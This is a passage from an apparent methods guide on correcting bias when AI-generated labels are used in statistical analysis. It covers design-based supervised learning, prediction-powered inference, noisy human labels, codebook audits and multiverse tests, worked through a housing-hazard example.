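Replacing an explanatory variable with corrected labels biases the regression slope toward zero. The slope in the repair-cost regression is a covariance divided by the variance of the hazard variable, and corrected values such as 187 greatly inflate that variance. If the agency used the AI label as the prediction and put the corrected labels from the 500/500 sample into the regression, the estimated slope would be about 140 instead of 4,000.

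DSL instead corrects what each item contributes to the equations that determine the slope. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, give the general form:

corrected contribution = contribution using prediction + (1 if checked, 0 if not) ÷ sampling probability × (contribution using reference label − contribution using prediction)

With one yes/no explanatory variable, only two totals in these equations depend on the labels: the number of hazardous buildings and the sum of their repair costs. The agency can correct both with the 500/500 sample, again using the AI label as the prediction. If the checked buildings have typical costs for their kind, the result is:

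| | Buildings | Repair costs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the coder | 6,480 | 20.88 million |
| Minus weighted false alarms | 2,877 | 2.88 million |
| Plus weighted misses | 374 | 1.87 million |
| Corrected total | 3,977 | 19.87 million |

Hazardous buildings then cost an average of 4,997 and the rest 1,001. The corrected slope is 3,996, while the uncorrected one was 2,205.

This correction uses each checked building's own repair cost, so it also works when the missed hazards are unusually expensive, whereas corrections based on an outside audit fail in that case. The prediction model can even use the repair cost to guess whether a building has a hazard. But the agency must know the repair cost of every building and the sampling probability of every checked building.

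### Tests and applications

In the original 2023 experiments, treating AI labels as correct led to substantial bias and invalid confidence intervals, even when the labels were 80% to 90% accurate. Those language models are now old, but DSL's validity does not depend on which model produces the labels.

DSL also works unchanged for images, because it uses only labels, predictions and probabilities. *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis* (Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies it to three questions: which visual features make protest photos seem violent, what images people shared on Twitter in the Black Lives Matter movement, and how US news outlets covered immigrant caravans.

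*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* runs the same regression several times, changing only which language model labels the outcome. Most models' labels biased the results, so the paper applies DSL to every task. It also uses several models' labels together in the prediction step to test whether this makes the corrected result less dependent on any one model.

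### Sending uncertain items to people

An analyst can also give every item its own sampling probability. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, call their version confidence-driven inference. For most estimates, the best probability is roughly proportional to the size of the error one would expect on the item:

sampling probability ∝ √(expected squared difference between AI label and human label)

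For the housing coder, this rule would assign about 414 checks to flagged reports and 586 to the others, which is close to the best split. In general, nobody knows the expected error before checking, so the method estimates it from the language model's stated confidence. The model labels a text and then, in reply to a second prompt, gives the probability that its label is right. As human labels arrive, the analyst fits a separate model to predict actual errors from stated confidence, and updates the sampling probabilities after every 50 to 100 labels.

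The final estimate weights each checked item's error by the inverse of the probability that the item was checked. Like PPI++, it also tunes how much weight the AI labels receive.

Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o and 500 human labels, aiming for 90% coverage. Each gain in the table is the percentage of extra human labels needed to reach the same precision without AI.

| Quantity estimated | Coverage, AI labels alone | Gain, random checks | Gain, confidence-driven checks |
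|---|---|---|---|
| Link between hedging and perceived politeness | 52% | −17% | 30% |
| Link between words like "we" and perceived politeness | 69% | −8% | 319% |
| Link between affirming words and concern about global warming | 0% | 14% | 103% |
| Share of left-leaning news texts | 2% | 21% | 30% |
| Share of right-leaning news texts | 90% | 61% | 64% |

Both methods that used human checks had coverage of at least 89% in every task. In the global warming task, where the model agreed most with humans, the AI labels alone gave a link in the wrong direction.

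However, the random-check method gave the AI labels full weight, while the confidence-driven method tuned their weight. Tuning alone can turn a loss into a gain, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from choosing items by confidence.

Confidence tracked accuracy in these tests. Gligorić and colleagues warn that when it does not, the estimate can be less precise than with uniform sampling, or even than with human labels alone. Tuning the weight protects against poor AI labels but not against a poor choice of items. Liu and colleagues had this problem with their near-perfect scores.

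### Minimum probabilities

Weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of being checked. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, apply this principle to a second round of expert review, in which the expert must also check some cases where the human coders agree.

Very small probabilities are almost as dangerous. Suppose the coder is highly confident about 80,000 of the unflagged reports, which contain 100 missed hazards, and the agency checks only 50 of them. In about 94% of draws, people find none of these hazards, so the estimate leaves out 0.1 points and the interval does not reflect the omission. In nearly all the other draws, they find one, which counts for 1,600 reports and adds 1.6 points to the estimate.

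A simple safeguard is to choose some of the checks at random from all the items. If 200 of the agency's 1,000 checks are a random draw from all 100,000 reports, every report has at least a 0.2% chance of being checked, and no checked report counts for more than 500 reports. The estimate will be somewhat less precise if the confidence scores are good, but the random draw limits the damage if they are not.

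Chew and Williams also caution that their correction may fail if staff selected items by undocumented rules. An analyst can try to estimate lost sampling probabilities from what the agency knows about each report. According to *LUCID* (2026), which uses DSL to correct AI ratings of reasoning steps, the method remains consistent if either the sampling probabilities or the prediction model is right. But estimated probabilities offer less protection than known ones, especially if staff chose reports for reasons nobody recorded.

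### Choosing between DSL and PPI

DSL and PPI give the same estimate of a share if the agency draws a simple random sample and uses the AI label as the prediction. With 1,000 checks among 100,000 reports, every checked error has a weight of 100. The average corrected outcome is the average AI label plus the average error in the checked sample, which is the PPI formula. Egami and Shin place both methods in one family, whose members differ in how they sample, train the prediction and improve precision.

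Newer forms of PPI also allow unequal sampling. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a version that groups answers by an AI judge's confidence and can assign more human checks to the uncertain groups. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, add inverse-probability weights to predict-then-debias, the method that corrects a slope directly. They compute its confidence interval with a bootstrap, so an analyst can use it with many kinds of regression without deriving a new variance formula. The method can also handle samples drawn in clusters, such as all the reports from a few randomly chosen streets.

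*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared DSL and PPI using logistic regressions on four datasets, with labels from four models, including DeepSeek v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, DSL had smaller errors than PPI and human labels alone at almost every sample size. On a dataset about misinformation, however, it did worse than both at every size. The researchers could not establish why, but suggest unstable weights as a possible explanation. They used at least 200 expert labels in every test because the corrections became unstable with fewer.

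PPI++ is the natural choice for estimating a share or a simple comparison from a random sample. It has one weight to tune, needs no separate prediction model, and is easier to explain to users of the result. DSL suits a planned regression, especially if the sampling probabilities were unequal, the AI label is an explanatory variable, or other data help to predict the coder's errors.

For the city-wide share of hazards, the agency may need neither. If it samples flagged and unflagged reports separately, the weighted count of human labels already uses all the information in the AI label. A DSL prediction based on that label alone would be nearly the same for every report in a group, so it would add almost nothing. DSL would improve on the weighted count only if the agency also had data, such as the AI coder's probabilities or a second model's labels, that separate real hazards from false alarms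 among the flagged reports or help find missed hazards among the unflagged ones.

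## When the human labels are wrong or missing

PPI, DSL and the other corrections estimate what the human checkers would have found if they had read every report. The corrected estimate therefore includes any mistakes the checkers make.

Suppose the agency's checkers find every real hazard but wrongly flag 1% of harmless reports. If they read all 100,000 reports, they would count 4,000 real hazards and 960 false ones. The corrected share therefore settles near 4.96% instead of the true 4%, however many reports they check. A better AI coder would not fix this. Even if a perfect one measured the share as exactly 4%, PPI would raise it to 4.96%.

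The measured-share formula applies to people as well as AI coders, so human false alarms matter most for rare categories. At a true share of 0.1%, the same checkers would put the share at 1.1%. Their errors do less damage in the repair fund, where District B would get about 7.0 million after correction, compared with 7.5 million in a correct split and 6.3 million without correction.

The remedy depends on why the labels are wrong. A labeler may overlook a line in a report, careful labelers may disagree about a borderline case, or the codebook may define the wrong concept.

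### Careless errors

Repeated labeling works well against careless errors. If three checkers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless reports, and their errors are independent, a majority vote wrongly flags only 0.03%. The corrected share then settles at 4.03%.

A third reading can change the majority only when the first two readers disagree, so the agency can skip it when they agree. Checking 1,000 reports this way takes about 2,020 readings instead of 3,000. Checking 2,000 reports once each would take about the same effort and lower the standard error of PPI++ from 0.45 to 0.38 points, but the estimate would be almost a full point too high.

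Voting doesn't remove errors that the readers share, and neither does adjudication, in which readers discuss their disagreements or an expert settles them. If all three readers misread the same 1% of reports, they vote for the wrong label on those reports and have no disagreement to settle. Agreement can also be artificially high. Schroeder and colleagues note that showing several annotators the same AI suggestion makes them agree more with each other.

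### Correcting toward the wrong target

Noisy human labels also shrink regression slopes. In the repair-cost example, a hazard adds 4,000 to a building's yearly costs. Nearly one in five of the buildings that the checkers flag has no hazard, so a regression on their labels estimates the effect at about 3,230. A correction based on those labels converges to the same figure.

*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) analyzes this problem using 14,164 human annotations of 10,489 nationally aired television ads. The annotations cover features that two people rarely agree on fully, such as whether an ad tells a story. When such a feature is the explanatory variable, the corrected coefficient equals the true one multiplied by the reliability of the human ratings. Reliability is the fraction of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between ads. At a reliability of 0.6, the corrected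 estimate of a true effect of 10 would approach 6, however many ads people check. The housing checkers' labels have a reliability of 0.80 and preserve 81% of the slope, close to what this rule predicts.

On the features where human raters disagreed most, uncorrected AI labels sometimes came closer than the human labels to a benchmark adjusted for reliability. The usual validation scores rarely reveal such cases because they count every departure from the human label as the model's error. *(Mis)Measuring the Drivers of Ad Performance* (Overgoor, Knight and Bart, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, used the human labels as the reference and found that standard models' labels could produce significant effects in the opposite direction from those the human labels produced. The later analysis implies that such a conflict doesn't by itself show which labels are wrong.

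The proposed remedy is to have a second, independent rater label the items whose outcome is known, then use one rater's label as an instrument for the other's. With the housing checkers, this gives a slope of about 4,040, which is slightly too steep because yes/no labels violate the classical assumptions. If the second checker repeated the first one's mistakes, the slope would stay at 3,230.

### Borderline items

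Careful inspectors may disagree about whether a loose stair rail is a serious hazard. Xu and colleagues propose a small test to estimate how much of a model's error comes from such ambiguity. Two qualified people who did not help set the reference labels label a sample, using the model's instructions and with no time limit. The method then attributes part of the model's errors to the task:

fraction due to the task = human error rate ÷ (human error rate + model error rate)

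If the two people disagree with the reference labels on 10% of items and the model does on 30%, the formula attributes a quarter of the model's errors to ambiguity. This split is rough, because the formula ignores whether people and the model err on the same items. Even if both erred on the same 10%, it would still attribute half of the model's errors to the model itself. Xu and colleagues also warn against pushing a model's agreement with the reference labels beyond the limit set by the task's ambiguity, because the model may then learn the noise and personal biases in those labels.

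More readings cannot settle a borderline case, so the agency has to decide whose judgment the total should reflect. Suppose all inspectors would flag 3% of reports, and 40% of inspectors would flag another 5%. The average inspector would flag 5% of reports, but a majority of all inspectors would flag only 3%. A panel of three voting on each report would flag 4.8%, and a panel of nine would flag 4.3%. To estimate the average inspector's figure, the agency needs only one randomly chosen inspector per checked report. Using the same inspector throughout would make the total reflect that person's habits.

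### Finding the source of a disagreement

When an AI label and a reference label differ, either can be wrong, and so can the rule behind them. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe an audit of the codebook in five steps:

1. Run the model on a development sample and find categories with low scores, or with a large gap between precision and sensitivity.
2. Find out which categories the model confuses them with.
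3. Read five to ten documents for each major confusion and decide what caused it.
4. Rewrite the codebook only where a repairable fault recurs in most of the documents read.
5. Test the old and new codebooks on separate documents.

Step 3 has four possible outcomes. If the written rule clearly supports the reference label, the model made the error. If the rule clearly supports the model's label, or if similar documents have different reference labels, the error is in the reference labels. If the rule is vague or contradicts itself, the codebook needs clearer wording. If the case can't be settled without a new criterion, a subject expert has to decide what the category should mean.

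Tai and Li tried the audit on a codebook for news reports of political violence in Pakistan, using Llama-3.3-70B. The model correctly labeled only 42% of the events in the "Other" category and mislabeled 30% as assassinations. Under the codebook, coders were to use "assassination" when a body was found with bullet wounds, even without evidence that someone had singled out the victim. Requiring that evidence and specifying when "Other" applies raised the F1 score for "Other" from 0.43 to 0.54 on 1,045 new documents.

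The model also found only 46% of government attacks on civilians. The reference labels appeared to be at fault, because the audit found near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses with different labels. Tai and Li left the relevant codebook rule unchanged, since rewriting it to raise the score would have fitted it to inconsistent labels.

A second codebook, for politicians' statements about European Union summits, shows how much a team's unwritten habits can matter. After several rounds of training, its coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. An AI coder, like those independent coders, has only the written codebook to work from.

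The audit is a limited check on a statistic. It covers only disagreements, so it cannot find items that the model and the checkers both got wrong. Some revisions also helped one model and hurt another. A higher score shows that the new wording makes the reference labels easier for a model to reproduce, but as Tai and Li point out, it does not show that the definition is right.

### A codebook that defines the wrong concept

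Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, separate errors in applying a definition from errors in the definition itself. They compared four codebooks that researchers use to count protests. One excludes events where protesters are violent, while another includes riots. One requires at least three participants, and another sets no minimum. A report that angry youths smashed shop windows can therefore be correctly labeled a protest under one codebook and not a protest under another.

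The right definition of a category depends on the research question. Halterman and Keith simulated a study of the effect of peaceful protests, in which these protests slightly raised an outcome and violent events strongly lowered it. Each of 250 runs had 10,000 documents with AI labels and 1,000 with expert labels, and DSL combined the two. When the codebook excluded violent events, the corrected estimates were unbiased, and better AI labels made them more precise. When the codebook did not mention violence, the corrected estimates were biased no matter how accurate the AI labels were, because the experts had followed the same incomplete codebook.

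The housing agency could make the same mistake. Suppose 2% of reports describe only a broken smoke alarm. The repair fund does not cover alarms, but the codebook counts them as serious hazards. Checkers who applied the codebook perfectly would agree on every report, and every corrected estimate would settle at 6%, including the 2% that the fund does not cover.

Halterman and Keith argue that language models make this mistake easier. Human coders given a vague definition ask whether strikes count or how many people must take part, while a model returns plausible labels even when those details are missing. They propose two tests for whether a codebook is complete. It should cover every aspect that experts consider relevant to the category and that could affect the result, and two experts working separately with only the text should agree almost perfectly. The smoke-alarm codebook would pass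 the agreement test, so the agency also has to compare the definition with the decision it will inform.

### Correcting without reference labels

Sometimes an agency has no reference labels. In August 2026, Egami and Shin published a method for this case that uses three or more imperfect coders. It builds on Dawid and Skene's 1979 idea that patterns of agreement among coders reveal each coder's error rates if the coders err independently.

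Suppose three AI coders label all 100,000 housing reports. Each has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.03, but the agency does not know these rates. The first two coders both flag about 3,326 reports. Independent coders rarely raise the same false alarm, so nearly all of these reports describe real hazards. The third coder flags 88% of them, which is close to its sensitivity. It also flags 3.04% of the reports that the first two both pass, which is close to its false positive rate.

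Algebra removes the small remaining gaps. Three yes/no labels have eight possible patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so seven of them carry information. There are also seven unknowns: the true share and two error rates for each coder. For any two coders, independence given the truth implies:

covariance of their labels = true share × (1 − true share) × d₁ × d₂

Here d is a coder's sensitivity minus its false positive rate. The three pairs give three such equations, and the three labels together give a fourth:

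T ÷ √(product of the three covariances) = (1 − 2 × true share) ÷ √(true share × (1 − true share))

T is the average product of the three coders' deviations, where a deviation is a label minus that coder's measured share. In the example, the left side is 4.69, which corresponds to a true share of 4%. The analyst can then calculate each d from the covariances and the error rates from the measured shares. Swapping "hazard" and "no hazard" would fit equally well, so the analyst must also assume that at least one coder is better than chance.

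For a regression, Egami and Shin apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to each label separately, replacing the measured share with the label's value of 1 or 0. The housing coder's label becomes about 1.11 for a flagged report and −0.03 for any other. These converted labels average 1 for members of the category and 0 for the rest. If the coders' errors are independent, the product of two or three coders' converted labels has the same averages. The method needs at least three coders because it combines these products so that small mistakes in the estimated error rates largely cancel.

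In a simulation based on 12,973 political ads, Egami and Shin generated labels with independent errors. With the three best coders, intervals based on a majority vote contained the true coefficient 1.8% of the time, compared with 94.8% for their method. Intervals based on a vote among 15 coders contained it only 54% of the time.

### When the coders share errors

The method assumes that the models make errors independently, which may not be true of language models. They learn from overlapping text, and developers often train one model on another's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this happens more with accurate models. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing the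 three most accurate models could therefore make the problem worse.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. These correlations are weaker evidence about labeling errors, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

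*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) provides a direct test in which GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 labeled 1,000 texts. Experts judged 65% of the texts toxic. All three models wrongly flagged the same 4.3% of the harmless texts, although independent errors would have produced an overlap of about 0.3%. Applying the three-coder formulas to the published frequencies gives a toxic share of 51%, further from the experts' 65% than GPT-4's uncorrected 56%. These models are old, but the formulas would not reveal correlated errors in newer ones either, since seven unknowns can fit seven frequencies exactly.

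Egami and Shin weaken the assumption by requiring independent errors only among texts that are alike in observed features, such as length, difficulty and a numerical summary of content. If long reports confuse every model, the analyst can estimate separate error rates for them. This does not help when every coder always flags a certain kind of report, because those labels do not distinguish reports of hazards from harmless ones.

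They also recommend choosing coders that are likely to fail in different ways. An analyst can put related models in one group and allow any dependence within it, as long as three groups remain independent of one another. People who have not seen the AI labels can form one of the groups, even if they are less accurate than the models. Using different prompts removes another source of shared error. With four coders, there are 15 informative frequencies and nine unknowns, so the analyst can test whether the statistical model fits. A poor fit is a reason to doubt the model's assumptions, but the groups may be dependent even when it fits well.

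Egami and Shin then tested the method on 1,412 Chinese online complaints, where they did not know whether the assumption held. They estimated how accusations of wrongdoing against local officials affected whether a complaint was reported upward. The method's 95% intervals contained the result from the full set of expert labels in 86% of resamples. Intervals based on a single model's labels contained it in 15% to 57% of resamples, and those from DSL with 500 expert labels in 98%. The method was much better than treating AI labels as correct, but its intervals were too narrow.

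The method also cannot correct a misunderstanding of the category that all the coders share. Without reference labels, it treats whatever best explains the coders' agreement as the "true" category. If all the coders wrongly count broken smoke alarms as serious hazards, the method will too.

Chen and colleagues do not assume independence. They prove that without this assumption, AI labels alone are compatible with any true share from 0% to 100%, so the analyst needs outside evidence about accuracy. If the housing agency could be sure that its coder's sensitivity was at least 0.85 and its false positive rate at most 0.04, the true share would lie between 2.6% and 7.6%. These limits hold regardless of which errors several coders share. They are too wide for dividing the fund, but the agency could use them to answer a simpler question, such as whether hazards exceed 2% of reports.

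An agency that can check even a small random sample can do better by using Egami and Shin's method for the prediction step in DSL, and they show how to do this. The checked items then correct any error left by shared mistakes, provided that the labels on those items are right.

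## Testing whether the conclusion survives another model, prompt or method

The housing agency chose one AI coder and one prompt, but it could reasonably have chosen others. To find out how much that choice matters, it can repeat the whole analysis with several models, prompts and corrections and compare the final results. Researchers call this a multiverse analysis.

### How to run the test

1. Before seeing any results, list the models, prompts and corrections that a careful analyst could defend.
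2. State what would count as a different conclusion, such as a change of more than 300,000 in a district's allocation.
3. Rerun the analysis under every combination, all the way to the allocation itself.
4. Publish all the results, including those that disagree.

Four models, three prompts and two corrections make 24 combinations. To save money, the agency can run them on a random subset of reports, as long as every combination labels the same ones. Otherwise, differences between the subsets would look like differences between the models.

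Suppose the agency adds two coders to its list, one stricter than the housing coder and one looser. Each coder's error rates are the same in both districts.

| Coder | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Measured share, A | Measured share, B | B's allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing coder | 0.90 | 0.03 | 4.7% | 8.2% | 6.3 million |
| Stricter coder | 0.80 | 0.01 | 2.6% | 5.7% | 6.9 million |
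| Looser coder | 0.95 | 0.06 | 7.8% | 11.3% | 5.9 million |
| Correct labels | 1.00 | 0 | 2.0% | 6.0% | 7.5 million |

The split of the fund fails the test because district B's allocation varies by about a million. A different decision may do better with the same labels. If the city sends an emergency team wherever hazards exceed 5% of reports, B qualifies under all three coders, but A qualifies only under the looser one.

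### What agreement can and cannot show

The correct allocation of 7.5 million lies outside the range of the three results. Every coder on the list raises false alarms, and false alarms always pull the split toward equal shares. The range is therefore not a confidence interval, and adding more coders of the same kind would not make it one.

If two coders lead to different allocations, at least one allocation is wrong, but matching allocations may also be wrong because models can share biases, such as the racial stereotypes that Törnberg found.

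Counting the results on each side does not show which conclusion is right. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, ask what anyone would learn if 60% of model and prompt combinations gave a positive relationship and 40% a negative one. The percentages depend on which combinations the analyst included, so 60% is not the probability that the relationship is positive.

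Ludwig and colleagues tested the effect of these choices on financial news from 2019. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and older ones, label headlines as good, bad or neutral news for the company. Each model was given nine prompts that differed in minor ways, such as the reply format or an instruction to act as a finance expert. They then regressed stock returns over one, five and ten days on the labels. The estimated relationship changed in size and direction with the model and prompt, although the headlines and returns stayed the same.

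### Which jobs are exposed to AI

Governments use scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI, and these scores have the same problem. The most widely cited ones come from a 2024 study by researchers at OpenAI, in which GPT-4 judged whether AI tools could significantly speed up each task in a job. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) applied the same rubric to the same tasks with three frontier models. The models' mean exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement fell as low as 57%.

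Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* lists the newer models as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Depending on the model, AI could affect 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks, and 3% to 51% of occupations were at high risk. Yin's opinion piece for IZA World of Labor instead applies the 14% to 51% range to highly exposed occupations, but the 3.6-fold difference in mean exposure fits Northwestern's description better.

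Ratings for some individual occupations varied even more. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed to AI, GPT-5 just over 50%, and Claude 80%.

Yin and colleagues then used the scores to estimate AI's effect on employment with a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time between more and less exposed groups. In data on individuals, the size of the coefficient varied 2.4-fold depending on which model produced the scores. In county data, the estimate changed from negative and significant to positive and insignificant.

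For such a reversal to occur, the models must have ranked occupations differently by exposure, and Yin reports that their rankings barely correlate. A difference in average scores alone cannot cause it. If one model gave every occupation 3.6 times the other's score, the coefficient would shrink by that factor, but its sign and significance would stay the same.

The reversal is weaker than some accounts suggest. Yin writes in an opinion piece that higher exposure predicted employment gains under one model, but that estimate, though positive, was statistically insignificant, so it is compatible with no effect or a small loss. The county results show that evidence of job losses depends on the choice of model, but not that AI created jobs.

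Part of the disagreement comes from how the models interpret the question. The Financial Times reports that Claude rated managers, from chief executives to factory supervisors, as highly exposed because it judged AI capable of supervising people. Gemini rated the same jobs very low. Better accuracy would not settle this, because the rubric leaves open what "exposed" means.

Newer models may also have more information about what AI can do. On average, GPT-5's scores were about twice GPT-4's. But GPT-4's scores match measured AI use best, perhaps because the newer scores reflect uses that have not yet spread. Yin and colleagues consider the whole approach circular because it uses the technology under study to do the measuring. They warn that updating the scores by running the old rubric on a new model shifts them systematically, which a reader could mistake for a change in the jobs.

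Data on actual AI use avoid this circularity, but the users of AI systems are not a representative sample of workers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, measured exposure from logs of conversations with these systems. Switching to another platform's data changed the estimated employment effect by a factor of 1.9, and consumer and business data from a single vendor gave effects with opposite signs. Mouchel (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, recommends basing exposure scores on evidence rather than a model's unaided judgment, and reassessing them periodically as AI improves.

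Nobody can yet say which scores are right because, as Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* points out, there is no outcome evidence to compare them with. Experts could rate a random sample of tasks under a clearer rubric, which would correct the models toward one definition of exposure but would not show whether exposure under that definition predicts job losses. Until there is outcome evidence, a government choosing occupations for retraining has good reason to follow Yin's advice and look at the results from several models, since an occupation's high rank under only one of them is a poor basis for spending.

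### How often AI labels change a conclusion

Baumann and colleagues ran the largest test of this problem. They coined the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions caused by the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether that choice is innocent or deliberate. The term alludes to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses of the same data until one gives a significant result.

The study's 37 labeling tasks came from 21 published papers on subjects such as political ideology, hate speech, misinformation and humor. The team formed the 2,361 hypotheses by dividing the texts for each task into two groups in various ways, for example Conservative and Labour manifestos, or tweets with and without the word "Trump". It then tested whether a category was more common in one group than in the other.

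Each of the 18 models labeled the texts with at least five prompts per task. For every hypothesis, the team ran a logistic regression with the human labels and another with each set of AI labels. A conclusion counted as wrong in three cases:

- False positive: only the AI labels gave a significant difference.
- Missed effect: only the human labels gave a significant difference.
- Wrong sign: both gave a significant difference, but in opposite directions.

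The headline risk is an average of two error rates. One is the rate of false positives among hypotheses where the human labels gave no significant difference. The other is the combined rate of missed effects and wrong signs among the rest. These are the results for four of the models and for labels assigned at random:

| Labels from | Overall risk | False positives | Missed effects | Wrong sign |
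|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

Random labels miss nearly every real difference, but they seldom create a false one because they are unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o produced false positives three times as often as random labels did. Equal error rates in both groups would mostly have shrunk the differences, so this result suggests that GPT-4o's error rates often differed between groups.

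Even when the AI labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was usually inaccurate. For GPT-4o, only 2.7% of the correctly detected differences were within 10% of the size estimated from the human labels.

The risk varied widely between tasks, from 5% for detecting humor to more than 65% for some models on ideology and on how texts frame an issue. Good labels did not guarantee a low risk. Labels with an F1 score of 0.96 had a risk of 16% in one task, while labels with an F1 score of 0.93 had a risk of 50% in another.

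Results close to the significance threshold of p = 0.05 were especially unreliable. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the AI labels produced a false positive in close to 70% of cases. Some of this is unavoidable, because a few changed labels can move a borderline result across the threshold. But error rates were also substantial far from the threshold, so even a very small p-value from AI labels does not guarantee a correct conclusion.

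Baumann and colleagues also looked for features that predict a wrong conclusion. Their statistical model explained only 15% of the variation. Whether there was a significant difference to begin with accounted for 57% of that explained part, the task for 21%, and distance from the threshold for 10%. Prompt style accounted for less than 1%. An analyst therefore has little basis for predicting whether a particular conclusion is correct.

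A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. Limiting the search to the seven best models still allowed a false positive for 70% of the hypotheses. The 94% figure is less surprising than it sounds, since 90 independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, would give at least one false positive 99% of the time. But a reader who sees only the published combination cannot know how many others the researcher tried.

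All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best known is GPT-4o. Current models are considerably more capable, so the 31% is not an estimate of today's error rate. Within the study, larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased. In the Llama family, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut the risk by about 14 points, and going to 70 billion cut it by another 5.

The comparison also assumes that the human labels are correct. The team made this assumption more reasonable by removing texts on which annotators disagreed, but a real project would have to label those borderline texts.

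### When the conclusions hold

Other researchers have found AI labels more dependable. In *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) relabeled the messages participants sent each other in three published experiments. Three models labeled every message five times, and the most common answer became the label. A new team of research assistants labeled the same messages using the same instructions.

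Baranski and colleagues used the disagreement between human coders as a benchmark for the models. The AI labels differed from the new team's labels by 4.2% on average, while the new team's labels differed from the original human labels by 2.8%, a gap that was not statistically significant. Measured by Cohen's kappa, the models agreed with the new team slightly better (0.75) than the new team agreed with the original labels (0.68).

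The main conclusions of all three papers survived. In one experiment, for instance, pairs of players reached the efficient outcome more often after one had promised to cooperate, whether the labels came from humans or AI. Some details did not survive at first, because groups of players had invented shorthand that the human coders understood but the models mislabeled. After the researchers explained these terms in the prompt, all the original results reappeared. They found the terms by comparing AI labels with human ones, so they recommend that humans always label part of the data.

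Running the same model again added almost nothing. Adding other models brought only a modest gain, which Baranski and colleagues attribute to biases the models share. For the housing agency's test, a second model is therefore more useful than a second run, but neither replaces human checks.

These results are compatible with those of Baumann and colleagues. A published main finding is often a strong effect, well away from the significance threshold, whereas many of the 2,361 hypotheses that Baumann and colleagues tested involved small or absent differences. Baranski and colleagues also knew which results to expect. An agency with a new question has no published answer to check its results against, so it can't use one to see that a prompt still needs work.

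Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, argue that older or weaker models are often good enough if the analyst corrects for their errors. They studied AI labels used as explanatory variables and corrected the estimated slopes using measured error rates. In one test, 14 OpenAI model versions inferred politicians' parties from their tweets in 11 countries. Error rates varied little between versions, and the correction worked across them. Bisbee and Spirling conclude that misclassification will rarely overturn a finding.

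That conclusion depends on the kind of error. Conditions were favorable for a regression because the two parties in each country were equally common in the data and errors hardly depended on the true party. In a second, harder test, three models missed 34% to 42% of offensive social media posts and wrongly flagged about 15% of the others. In simulations based on these figures, the correction could fail or inflate the estimate. Bisbee and Spirling therefore still require a sample with trusted labels, partly to check whether errors are related to the outcome or the controls. They accept labels from people or from a state-of-the-art model, but such a model's errors would carry over into the correction.

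### What correction adds to the test

If the agency corrects each coder's counts with a random human-checked sample from each district, all three sets of counts should give district B about 7.5 million, apart from sampling error. Ludwig and colleagues make this point in general terms. Each model and prompt has its own bias, so uncorrected results estimate different numbers. Correcting them with human-checked items makes them all estimate the same number, which makes it much harder to get a preferred result by choosing a particular model.

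An analyst could still pick the most favorable corrected estimate, because each one has sampling error. If the estimates all use the same human-checked sample, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because an unrepresentative sample would shift them all together.

Ludwig and colleagues tested correction on the US Congress bills whose AI labels had given unstable regression results. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 bills and used human labels for 250 bills in each sample. The uncorrected estimates were badly biased for most combinations of topic, model and prompt, while the corrected estimates were close to unbiased for every combination. The corrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Results were similar with only 125 human labels.

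Baumann and colleagues were less impressed by correction. They compared 21 remedies, which combined three ways of choosing items to check, three ways of using the human labels, and three ways of choosing the model. How they chose the items made little difference, but how they used the labels mattered a great deal:

- Human labels alone gave false positives in about 10% of cases with only 100 labels.
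- Adding human labels to the AI labels without a correction left false positives at 30% to 38%.
- DSL and confidence-driven inference brought false positives down to about the nominal 5%, but missed up to 60 percentage points more real effects than the uncorrected mixture.

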